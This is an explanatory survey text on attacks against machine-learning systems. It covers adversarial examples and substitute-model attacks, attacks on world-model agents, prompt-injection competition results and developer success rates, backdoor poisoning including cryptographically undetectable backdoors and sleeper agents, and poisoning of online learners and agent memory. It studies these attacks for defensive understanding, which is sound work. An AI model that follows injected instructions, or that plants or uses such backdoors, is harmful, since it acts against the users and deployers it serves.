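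Over a small enough range of inputs, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of features, and the repeated steps correct for the error in this approximation.

A limit on every pixel is only one way to define the allowed range. Vassilev and colleagues' list of the best-known failures of vision systems includes stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs and people misidentified because of their glasses. An attacker who wears printed glasses can greatly change the pixels the glasses cover but has no control over the rest of the image.

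### Attacks without access to the model

Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access. An attacker who can only send inputs and read scores can estimate it by slightly raising and lowering each feature in turn and comparing the two scores. For 10,000 features, that takes 20,000 queries for a single step. Practical attacks need fewer queries. The Square Attack, for example, changes one square patch of an image at a time and keeps the changes that move the scores towards a wrong answer. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong answer and move it gradually towards the original while the answer stays wrong.

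An attacker can also avoid most of these queries by preparing the attack on a substitute model, as the spammer did in "Bayes vs. Bayes" by training a second filter. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes the general method, in which an attacker queries a model to copy it, then uses the copy to craft adversarial examples.

The copy does not have to be very good. If the substitute in the 10,000-feature example has the correct sign for 75 per cent of the weights, 7,500 changes push the target's score in the intended direction and 2,500 push it back, so the score moves by 0.5 instead of 1. Even with 60 per cent of the signs correct, the score moves by 0.2, about twenty times as far as random noise would move it. Models trained on similar data for the same task tend to rely on similar features, so a substitute often has far more than half of the signs right.

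Attackers can also use query access for privacy attacks, which work out whether a particular record was in the training data or recover pieces of that data. Other attacks aim to make the model slow instead of wrong. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes inputs that fill an object detector's intermediate results with phantom objects, which a later step must compare with one another. It also cites a report of a single innocuous-looking prompt that made a reasoning model generate tens of thousands of tokens. The final answer can stay correct in such attacks, so checking accuracy alone may not detect them.

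### False observations and hostile opponents

An agent chooses its next action based on what it observes, so one false observation can lead it into a situation it would otherwise have avoided. An attacker can edit the observations directly, for instance by altering the camera image before it reaches the policy.

In a game with several players, an attacker may be able to steer a deployed model through ordinary moves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), using simulated games between two humanoid robots. They kept the victim's policy fixed and trained opponents against it by reinforcement learning. The opponents won reliably without playing the game well, and their movements looked random and uncoordinated. The victim observed their bodies, and these odd movements put it in situations that its policy handled badly.

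An agent that uses a world model can also carry the effect of a false image into later steps through its internal state. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this harms unpoisoned agents. Their main target was DreamerV3, which they attacked on 26 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks. The attacker could change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ levels on a scale of 0 to 255 but could not alter the environment, the rewards or the agent's parameters.

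WMAttack mainly searches for good settings for existing attacks, several of which refine projected gradient descent. The attacker has to choose a method, a value of $\varepsilon$, and the number of steps and restarts, and each combination takes several episodes to test. The search starts with settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour. After each round, it uses the results and adjustments proposed by a small language model to decide what to try next.

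Guo and colleagues report the effect as a normalised drop in reward,

$$D = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{adv}}}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1}$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the agent's average return without the attack and $J_{\text{adv}}$ its return under attack. The drop is close to 1 if a large positive score falls to zero, and it can exceed 1 in games where the score can become negative. The average was 1.034 on Atari and 0.682 on the control tasks. Random search over the same settings reached only 0.446 and 0.352.

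One game, Private Eye, accounts for much of the Atari average. The drop there was 7.146, and without that game the average is about 0.79, compared with about 0.41 for random search. WMAttack still outperforms random search, but an average above 1 overstates the drop in a typical game. In Freeway, the attack changed more than half of the agent's actions, yet the drop was exactly zero, as it was with every other method. The agent may not have been scoring in Freeway even without an attack.

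The choice of attack method made a large difference. Against a four-legged robot that had learned to run, the method that most often won on Atari left the score slightly higher, while another, called FAB, cut it by 64 per cent. A developer who had tried only the Atari method would have concluded that the robot was robust. Attacks without access to the gradient were usually weaker. In a pole-balancing task, the Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, lowered the return by 0.1 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for FAB. In a finger-spinning task, however, the Square Attack lowered it by 73 per cent and FAB by 61 per cent.

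Some attacks made more than tiny changes to the image. On the control tasks, the strongest attacks all used an $\varepsilon$ of 10, or about 4 per cent of the brightness range. In 14 of the 26 Atari games, the strongest attacks used 20 or more. In six of those games, $\varepsilon$ was above 20, the upper limit Guo and colleagues give for their search, so the comparison with the other search methods may not be entirely like for like.

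Agents of other designs were vulnerable too. Over ten tasks each, the average drop was 0.621 for TD-MPC2 and 0.550 for IRIS, whose world model is a transformer. All the experiments edited simulated images digitally, and most of the attack methods need access to the agent's internals. The attacks also aimed only to lower the score, whereas the poisoned checkpoints of Riaño and colleagues could steer an agent towards a chosen action.

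### Instructions and data in one channel

Attacks on language models by users differ from attacks by third parties. A user who attacks a model usually wants it to break its owner's rules, which is called jailbreaking. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. Many papers instead use "prompt injection" for both, calling attacks by the user "direct" and attacks through outside content "indirect".

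In one test scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a marketing email from the attacker that instructs the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant follows the instruction, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The attacker doesn't need access to the account, because the assistant acts with the user's permissions.

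The assistant may obey because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. SQL injection was a similar problem in databases, caused by programs that built commands by pasting in whatever a user had typed. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, so developers mark the different parts of the input and train models to give priority to the developer's and the user's instructions. But the model reads the markers as part of the same text, and the learned priority can fail on unfamiliar text.

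The model also can't ignore every instruction in a document. To summarise an email that asks for a reply by Friday, it has to understand the request. A user may even want it to follow a document's instructions, such as the installation steps for a piece of software. Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user intended, and the model may not be able to tell either from the text alone.

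The damage a malicious input can do depends on what the model can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. If the agent saves what it reads, the text can also influence later sessions.

### What public competitions measured

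Attackers cannot adjust text directly in small numerical steps, because words are discrete. Programs can still search for effective wording, but much of the best evidence comes from people who tried attacks by hand for prize money.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks through outside content worked in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks by the user. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, at 36.8 per cent compared with 4.2 per cent. The paper also describes a benchmark made from attacks that had already worked. One attack per task made models break their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of the tasks, and for most models ten attacks raised the share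 to nearly 100 per cent.

A later competition tested injection through outside content. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attack normally counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of this. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second condition lowers these figures considerably, since Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, whether or not its reply revealed this.

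The competitions used different models, tasks and definitions of success, and one counted sessions while the other counted attempts. The fall from 27.1 per cent to single digits therefore does not measure progress over the year.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8 per cent), followed by those that operated a computer through its screen (3.1 per cent) and those that wrote code (2.5 per cent). Some models did not follow this pattern. For example, 16.2 per cent of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it was operating a computer through its screen.

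The most successful of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified was to write text that looked like the model's own reasoning, which worked in 4.3 per cent of attempts. This fits the explanation that models cannot reliably tell where text came from. However, the organisers had turned off extended reasoning for most of the models, and the strategy might work better or worse with it on.

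Attacks also transferred between models, much as adversarial examples do. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore benefit from developing attacks on a strong model even if the target is weaker. One template, which used the claim that the model was in a simulation, worked with minimal changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

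More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a test of difficult science questions correlated only weakly with resistance to injection, and with so few models the correlation could easily be due to chance. The developer mattered more, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were generally the most resistant.

The competition gave participants advantages that an outside attacker would rarely have. They could read the conversation in advance, knew exactly which action to aim for and saw the result of each attempt. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The rates do not cover attackers who adapt over several turns, and a rate of 0.5 per cent can still matter for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day.

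### What developers report

Some developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, what the agent is doing and whether safeguards outside the model are on.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a benchmark of strong attacks from Gray Swan, the security firm that also ran both competitions. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with and without added safeguards. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's comparison of Opus 5 with other models. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the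 stated number of attempts.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, strong attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Coding, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% |
| Screen control, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| Screen control, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 57.1% |
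| Gray Swan, indirect injection | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.5% |
| | | 15 | 5.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| | | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 15 | 2.6% |
| | Muse Spark | 15 | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it controlled a screen, most attackers who kept trying succeeded. A single figure for the model would therefore be misleading about both settings. Added safeguards made attacks on screen control less successful, but an attacker given 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

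The same model's failure rate can also vary considerably with the set of attacks used. Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5 per cent of attempts in the open competition, where many entries were experiments that didn't work on any model. It failed in 2.5 per cent of attempts using attacks that had already worked on at least one model, and in 4.7 per cent on Gray Swan's strong attacks.

If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

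$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For Opus 4.5, with $p$ at 4.7 per cent, this gives 38 per cent after 10 attempts and over 99 per cent after 100. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent, probably because attackers quickly break the easy tasks but may fail at the hard ones however often they try. The success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for a hundred, and the prediction can be far too high as well as too low.

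Prompt injection also failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios in which it used a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article describes this as a result in Anthropic's own software, so safeguards around the model may have contributed. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2 per cent. Real attackers also adapt to the defences they face. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work in which attacks designed for particular defences got past several that had reported attack success rates of zero. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

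## Attacks that need both phases

An attacker who can influence a model's training can give it a backdoor, a weakness built in during the preparation phase that takes effect in the control phase, when an input contains the trigger. The attacker then doesn't have to search for an input that fools the model.

Tests on ordinary inputs are unlikely to reveal the attack before the attacker uses the trigger. If a trigger appears by chance in one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it. Even if it does, the developer sees only one more error among the usual ones.

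### The two conditions

Write $f_{\hat\theta}$ for the model that honest training would have produced and $f_{\tilde\theta}$ for the backdoored one. Let $T(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $t(x)$ the output the attacker wants. For ordinary inputs from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and some small $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$, a backdoor satisfies

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f_{\tilde\theta}(x) \neq f_{\hat\theta}(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f_{\tilde\theta}(T(x)) = t(x)\big] \ge 1-\eta$$

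The first condition is that the model's behaviour on clean inputs stays almost unchanged. The second is that the attack success rate is high when the trigger is present.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a weaker form of the first condition. They required only that the backdoored model reach the accuracy the customer expects on held-out data, because the customer can check that. Two models can each be 90 per cent accurate and still disagree on as many as 20 per cent of inputs, so the attacker can meet this requirement with a model that differs from a clean one on some inputs.

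### BadNets

Vassilev and colleagues credit BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In this attack, a customer specifies a network's architecture and pays another company to train it. An attacker inside that company could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the customer would notice the extra parts. The attacker therefore has to train the specified network both to perform its normal task and to respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues did this by copying training images, adding the trigger and a false label to each copy, and including the copies in the training data.

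The first trigger in BadNets was a single bright pixel in the corner of images of handwritten digits, where clean images are always dark. The paper tested all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09 per cent of the triggered images did not receive the false label.

They then attacked a detector for American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a sticky note as the trigger. The backdoored network labelled 90.3 per cent of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network trained without the backdoor. The backdoored network also misread a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow note stuck on it. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from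 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, which a customer could have noticed by checking each type of sign separately.

In their last experiment, Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when a customer adapts the network to a new task. They retrained a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9 per cent on clean signs and 61.6 per cent on triggered ones, compared with 70.2 per cent on triggered signs for a network without the backdoor. Amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger, before the customer received the network, lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1 per cent but also cut accuracy on clean signs to 68.3 per cent.

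This was a fairly mild test of survival. The retraining changed only the network's last three layers, not the earlier ones, which had learned to recognise the trigger. The attack also only had to cause mistakes, not specific wrong outputs.

### Who has to supply the trigger

Vassilev and colleagues state that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. BadNets fits this description, but many other backdoors need less control or have different requirements.

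During preparation, an attacker can use access other than control of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues add that controlling the source code can be enough when a customer outsources training. The malicious simulator Daze and the poisoned world-model checkpoints also planted backdoors without touching the victim's own data.

Every backdoor needs a change to the model and a later input that contains the trigger, but the attacker may not have to supply that input in the control phase. The command-line agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* responded to a kind of file path that occurs naturally on the intended victim's machines, so the victim's own work would supply the trigger. A date can also serve as a trigger that occurs without any action by the attacker.

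Attackers can also act in both phases when one would have been enough, because combining them makes the attack cheaper or more effective.

### Sharing the work between model and input

The file detector at the start showed a simple case, in which ten poisoned files almost halved the change that a malicious file needed. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied this kind of exchange in deep networks. Their attacker wants a particular input $x$ to receive a false label $t_x$ and may change both the input and the model:

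$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{x'}\ \ell(f_\theta(x'), t_x)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon, \quad S(\theta) \le \delta$$

Here $S(\theta)$ measures how much the altered model's answers change on other inputs. With $\delta = 0$, the attacker cannot change the model, and the problem becomes ordinary evasion. With $\varepsilon = 0$, it becomes targeted poisoning. If every input must receive the same change and the same false label, the solution is a backdoor whose trigger and model are optimized for each other.

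The attack alternates between the two changes. The attacker holds the model fixed and improves the input by projected gradient descent, then holds the input fixed and retrains the model on the original data mixed with copies of the altered input. The process usually settled within 20 rounds.

Pang and colleagues compared combined attacks with pure evasion and pure poisoning. On traffic signs, making 5 per cent of the input change that pure evasion needed reduced side effects on other inputs by more than 48 per cent compared with pure poisoning. On the small images of CIFAR-10, allowing 10 per cent of the side effects of pure poisoning reduced the necessary input change by 37 per cent compared with pure evasion.

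These relative figures make some of the reductions in accuracy loss look larger than they are. Pure poisoning lowered accuracy on other traffic signs by only 0.27 per cent, so halving that loss makes little difference. The reduction matters more on the ImageNet subset, where the loss was 3.83 per cent.

The geometry of the model's decision boundary may explain why the exchange is so uneven. To misclassify one unaltered input, poisoning has to push the boundary out until it reaches that input, and everything else inside the resulting bulge gets the wrong label too. If the input moves part of the way towards the boundary, the bulge can be shallower. For a shallow spherical bulge of height $h$ in $d$ dimensions, the volume is roughly proportional to

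$$h^{(d+1)/2}$$

With $d = 50$, reducing the height by 5 per cent cuts the volume by almost three quarters. Real decision boundaries aren't spherical, but Pang and colleagues prove that in this simplified picture the volume always falls by a larger proportion than the height.

Acting in both phases also made attacks succeed that would otherwise have failed. In a test on images of skin lesions, evasion and poisoning were each limited to a fifth of their full strength. The model's average confidence in the false label was about 25 per cent with evasion alone, 40 per cent with poisoning alone and over 80 per cent with both.

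An attacker can use the same trade-off to avoid detection. On the ImageNet subset, as changes to the input grew larger, the share of attacks caught by one input detector rose from 17 to 53 per cent, while the share caught by a detector that examines the model fell from 63 to 44 per cent. An attacker who knows whether the victim checks the input or the model can therefore make more of the change in the other. All of these attacks were white-box, and the attacker could edit the model directly.

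### Messages that shape an agent's learning

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studies a much weaker attacker, who can only add a message to an agent's observations. The message doesn't hide the rest of the observation or affect the rewards or the environment's dynamics. Such an attacker might rent an interactive billboard that appears in the background of a self-driving car's training data, or add tags to content that a recommender system learns from.

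These messages don't affect what an agent learns during training if it keeps a separate table entry for each observation, because the attacker always sends the same message in a given state, so each state still has one entry. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so what it learns from a message in one state can interfere with its behaviour in another.

Lu and colleagues use two rules for choosing messages so that they can control the agent after training. In one task, a robot arm learns to reach for a blue circle. During training, the first rule creates false associations between messages and movements. After training, the second rule uses those associations to make the arm reach for a yellow circle instead.

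The attacker develops the two rules together by trying small random variations and moving towards those that work best. Each trial requires training a new victim from start to finish. For a simple pole-balancing task, one graphics processor could train more than eight million victims in about two hours.

The attacker can apply the second rule only once to a real victim, whose parameters they have never seen. Lu and colleagues found evidence that the first rule learned to make trained victims more alike, which makes the second rule's task easier. The preparation phase can therefore plant a response and also reduce what the attacker needs to know later.

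Lu and colleagues call the result a backdoor, so it fits NIST's statement if a changing stream of messages counts as a trigger. However, the tasks were small, and the method depends on rehearsing against simulated victims. Rehearsing the full training of a self-driving car millions of times would take far more computation.

### Poisoning that helps a privacy attack

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2022 that training-time access can also strengthen a later privacy attack. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a certain record was in the training data. This is difficult if the record resembles many others, because the model will give the right answer whether or not it was trained on that record.

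A simple model shows how poisoning can help an attacker find out whether a record was in the training data. Suppose the model memorises its training data and, for each input, outputs the share of each label among the training records with exactly that input. If there are no such records, it uses similar ones instead. Without poisoning, it gives the correct label a probability of 100 per cent whether or not the record was present. If the attacker adds one copy of the record with a wrong label, that probability is 50 per cent when the true record is present and zero when it is absent, so the attacker can tell the two cases apart with a single query.

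This attack involves both phases but is consistent with NIST's statement. After deployment, the attacker needs only query access, which NIST lists separately from control over testing data. Membership inference also works without poisoning, though less well.

Attacks can also be combined within a single phase. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) combined pairs of inference-time attacks and deliberately left out backdoors. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, adding adversarial examples raised the accuracy of a membership inference attack from 66.4 to 85.1 per cent. The attacker measures how much noise is needed to change the model's answer and uses this as an additional clue about membership.

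In another combination, the attacker first estimates how common a property is in the victim's training data, then uses the estimate to build a balanced dataset for training a second attack. This raised the second attack's accuracy from 50.0 to 89.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues call this step "preparation", but it takes place on the attacker's machine and leaves the victim's model unchanged.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

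A BadNets customer could in principle find the backdoor by testing the right sticker or examining the right neurons. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether an attacker can prevent such detection. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to the application.

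The backdoor is called undetectable if, without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The strength of the guarantee depends on whether the customer can only query the model or can also inspect its parameters.

One backdoor construction, designed for the case where customers can only query the model, uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's normal answer. To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs the first part with the secret key and writes the signature into the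 second.

Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Seeing other triggered inputs doesn't help, because a signature for one message is useless for another. By contrast, anyone who sees the BadNets sticker can copy it. This construction works for any classifier, provided secure signatures exist. But it doesn't hide the signature check, so a customer who inspects the network might notice something unusual.

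The second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a classifier of the form

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The honest algorithm draws the vectors $g_i$ at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the weights $w_i$. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks the same but hides a secret vector $k$. For every $i$, the product $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a half, give or take a whole number. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts each cosine by half a period:

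$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x+k\rangle + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision reverses no matter what weights training produces. Detecting the hidden vector would require solving a high-dimensional lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard and use to protect data against future quantum computers.

The attacker follows the customer's algorithm on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who demanded proof that the training was correct would therefore also need proof that the randomness was genuine. Anyone who obtains an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get $k$, a weakness that the signature version avoids. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a single backdoor could combine the advantages of both constructions.

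The result also limits what testing can establish about evasion attacks. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the resulting classifier would have an adversarial example near every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a classifier that had none.

### What the theorem leaves open

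The theorem relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. Its main limitation is that the second construction and a similar one for another activation function apply only to networks with a single hidden layer of random features that training never changes. Developers normally train all the layers of a deep network, which could destroy the hidden structure. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training.

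"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that any network, including one with the signature backdoor, can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every possible loss. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged. A customer who tried to fine-tune it would presumably notice that their training had no effect.

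The theorem also assumes that the attacker trains the model or alters it after training, so it does not show that someone who only contributes 250 documents to a training set can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because existing methods look for the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave.

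Khaddaj and colleagues, as summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, found that without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor created by poisoned data is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If the backdoor is the strongest feature, however, a defender can identify the training examples that created it. Whether a backdoor is detectable therefore depends on what the defender can assume, even when the attacker uses no cryptography.

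Tampering with randomness may also threaten networks trained in the usual way. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. An attacker who controls which parts are switched off could lower the model's accuracy on chosen classes. This attack uses the same kind of access, but it doesn't extend the proof of undetectability to ordinary deep networks.

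### What has to go right for the attacker

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* examines a scenario in which a dormant backdoor makes many agents destroy data. Once planted, the backdoor must stay in place until someone needs it. For the attack to succeed, the trigger must then reach the agents, the agents must have permission to act on something valuable, and the victim must fail to contain the damage or restore what was lost.

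Whether a backdoor will survive later training is hard to predict from its initial success rate. For the command-line agent, survival depended heavily on the choice of trigger. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, language models whose planted behaviour survived some later tuning. An attacker who publishes a model usually can't know what training its users will add, or check whether the backdoor still works afterwards.

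Attackers have to compromise when choosing a trigger. A rare string is unlikely to appear in the developer's tests, but the attacker has to get it into the model's input, past any filtering or rewriting. The attacker doesn't have to insert a trigger that occurs naturally, but it may also appear during testing or in inputs from users the attacker isn't targeting. Physical triggers have to work at different angles and distances. Gu and colleagues could scale their sticker to the size of each sign in the training images, but had no data on the sign's angle.

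As with prompt injection, the damage also depends on what the model can do. An agent can steal data only if it can read the data and send it over a connection that its owner allows, and the attacker can receive it. A model running on an isolated computer cannot send anything to the attacker, whatever its parameters contain.

The whole chain is at most as likely to succeed as its least likely step. Multiplying success rates from separate experiments would not reliably estimate its overall success rate, because the experiments used different models and conditions, and success at one step may affect the next.

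The *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no publicly documented case of its full scenario up to 5 August 2026. That scenario requires damage across many agents and a failed recovery, so a backdoor that worked against a single victim would not count.

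## Systems that keep learning after deployment

In many systems, training and use overlap. A recommender adjusts to every click, a spam filter retrains on last week's mail, and an assistant saves notes that it will read later. A single input to one of these systems can therefore belong to both phases, which is the main objection to a two-phase scheme.

### Learners that update on every input

An online learner changes its parameters each time an item arrives:

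$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the item and $f$ is the update rule, such as one step of gradient descent. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who can replace each item with an altered one, $a_t$, before it reaches the learner. Online shops are an obvious target because their users generate the data. The attacker knows the update rule and the starting model and sees each item as it arrives, but does not know the later items or the distribution they come from. At every step, the attacker's cost is

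$$\lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)$$

The first term measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, the second measures the size of the alteration, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Unlike someone who poisons a fixed dataset, an online attacker can watch the model respond and adjust. The attacker in this study estimates the distribution from the items so far, plans several alterations ahead, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next item arrives. If the estimate is wrong by a total of $\varepsilon$, the attacker's discounted cost exceeds that of a fully informed attacker by at most

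$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step. This guarantee is weak. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it allows an excess of $9\,C_{\max}$, when the worst possible total is only $10\,C_{\max}$. The better evidence is experimental: Zhang and colleagues report near-optimal attacks on both synthetic and real data.

How long the damage lasts depends on how quickly the learner forgets old data. Suppose it keeps a running average and moves it 1 per cent of the way towards each new item. An item that is 10 too high raises the average by 0.1, and half of that error is gone after 69 clean items. To hold the average 1 above the true value, the attacker has to keep raising the incoming items by 1 on average.

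However, clean data corrects only the estimates it bears on. In *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, Yu, Kang and Zhang exploited this in agents that train on stored records and then keep learning as they act. They altered the rewards in 2 per cent of the records to make the agent overestimate the value of its actions.

Suppose one action is worth 10 and another 2, and the poison raises the agent's estimates of both by 9, to 19 and 11. The agent still picks the better action, so it looks normal before deployment. Once it starts learning online, experience brings the first estimate down to 10. The agent has not tried the second action, so that estimate stays at 11 and the agent switches to the worse action. In four simulated environments, performance held up during offline training and dropped when online learning began. Yu and colleagues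 expect the agent to recover given enough clean experience, so they try to make the initial drop deep and long.

### One input through a retrained detector

Many developers retrain periodically instead of after every input. The file detector from the first worked example shows how this affects an attacker's input. It starts with 100 benign and 100 malicious files and a threshold of 5, and the attacker has a malicious file that scores 6. Suppose the developer retrains every month and adds each file that passed without complaint to the benign examples.

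In an ordinary evasion attack, the attacker pads the file until it scores 4.95 and passes. At the end of the month, the same file becomes a training example labeled "benign" and raises the threshold by about 0.015. If the attacker sends 50 such files a month, each scoring just under the current threshold, the detector changes as follows.

| Version of the detector | Threshold | Score of the attacker's 50 files that month |
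|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 5.49 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 5.80 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 6.01 | none needed |

The fourth version of the detector lets the original, unmodified file through. The attacker had no access to the training set; the false labels came from the detector's own mistakes.

The attack's success depends heavily on the developer's choices. If an analyst correctly labels the padded file as malicious, that file lowers the threshold by about 0.015 and the attack backfires. If 1,000 genuine benign files also arrive in the first month, the threshold rises only to 5.06. If the developer trains only on the latest month's files, the poison disappears after one version unless the attacker sends more. The SWAAP attack on world models relied on a similar routine of fine-tuning on fresh logs.

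Slow poisoning is also hard to notice where the data changes naturally. The decoder in a brain-computer interface turns brain signals into commands, and it needs regular recalibration because the signals shift with medication, disease and electrode contact. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, warn that engineers may mistake a gradual attack for this natural drift, and that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish the two. In an experiment they describe, a radio transmitter about three metres away injected false signals through walls into the electrode wires. The experiment attacked decoders in use, but if a system saved those signals for recalibration, they would also affect its next version.

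### Text that stays in documents and memory

An attack on a language-model agent can persist without any change to the model's parameters. Many agents search a document store, and an attacker who can edit a web page or support ticket indexed there can add text that the search will return for certain questions. The text stays available until somebody removes it from the index, which may be long after the original page has gone.

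Agents also write to memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the memory after session $t$ as

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

where $\tau_t$ is the record of the session and $U$ is whatever the memory software does with it. This has the same form as the online learner's update, with memory in place of parameters. In one of their examples, an email falsely says that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. An agent that saves the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice as well.

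Yang and colleagues added the attacker's text to a single tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, using both basic attack text and text that another language model had improved through trial runs. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in the first session, and the share of all tasks in which it did so in later sessions.

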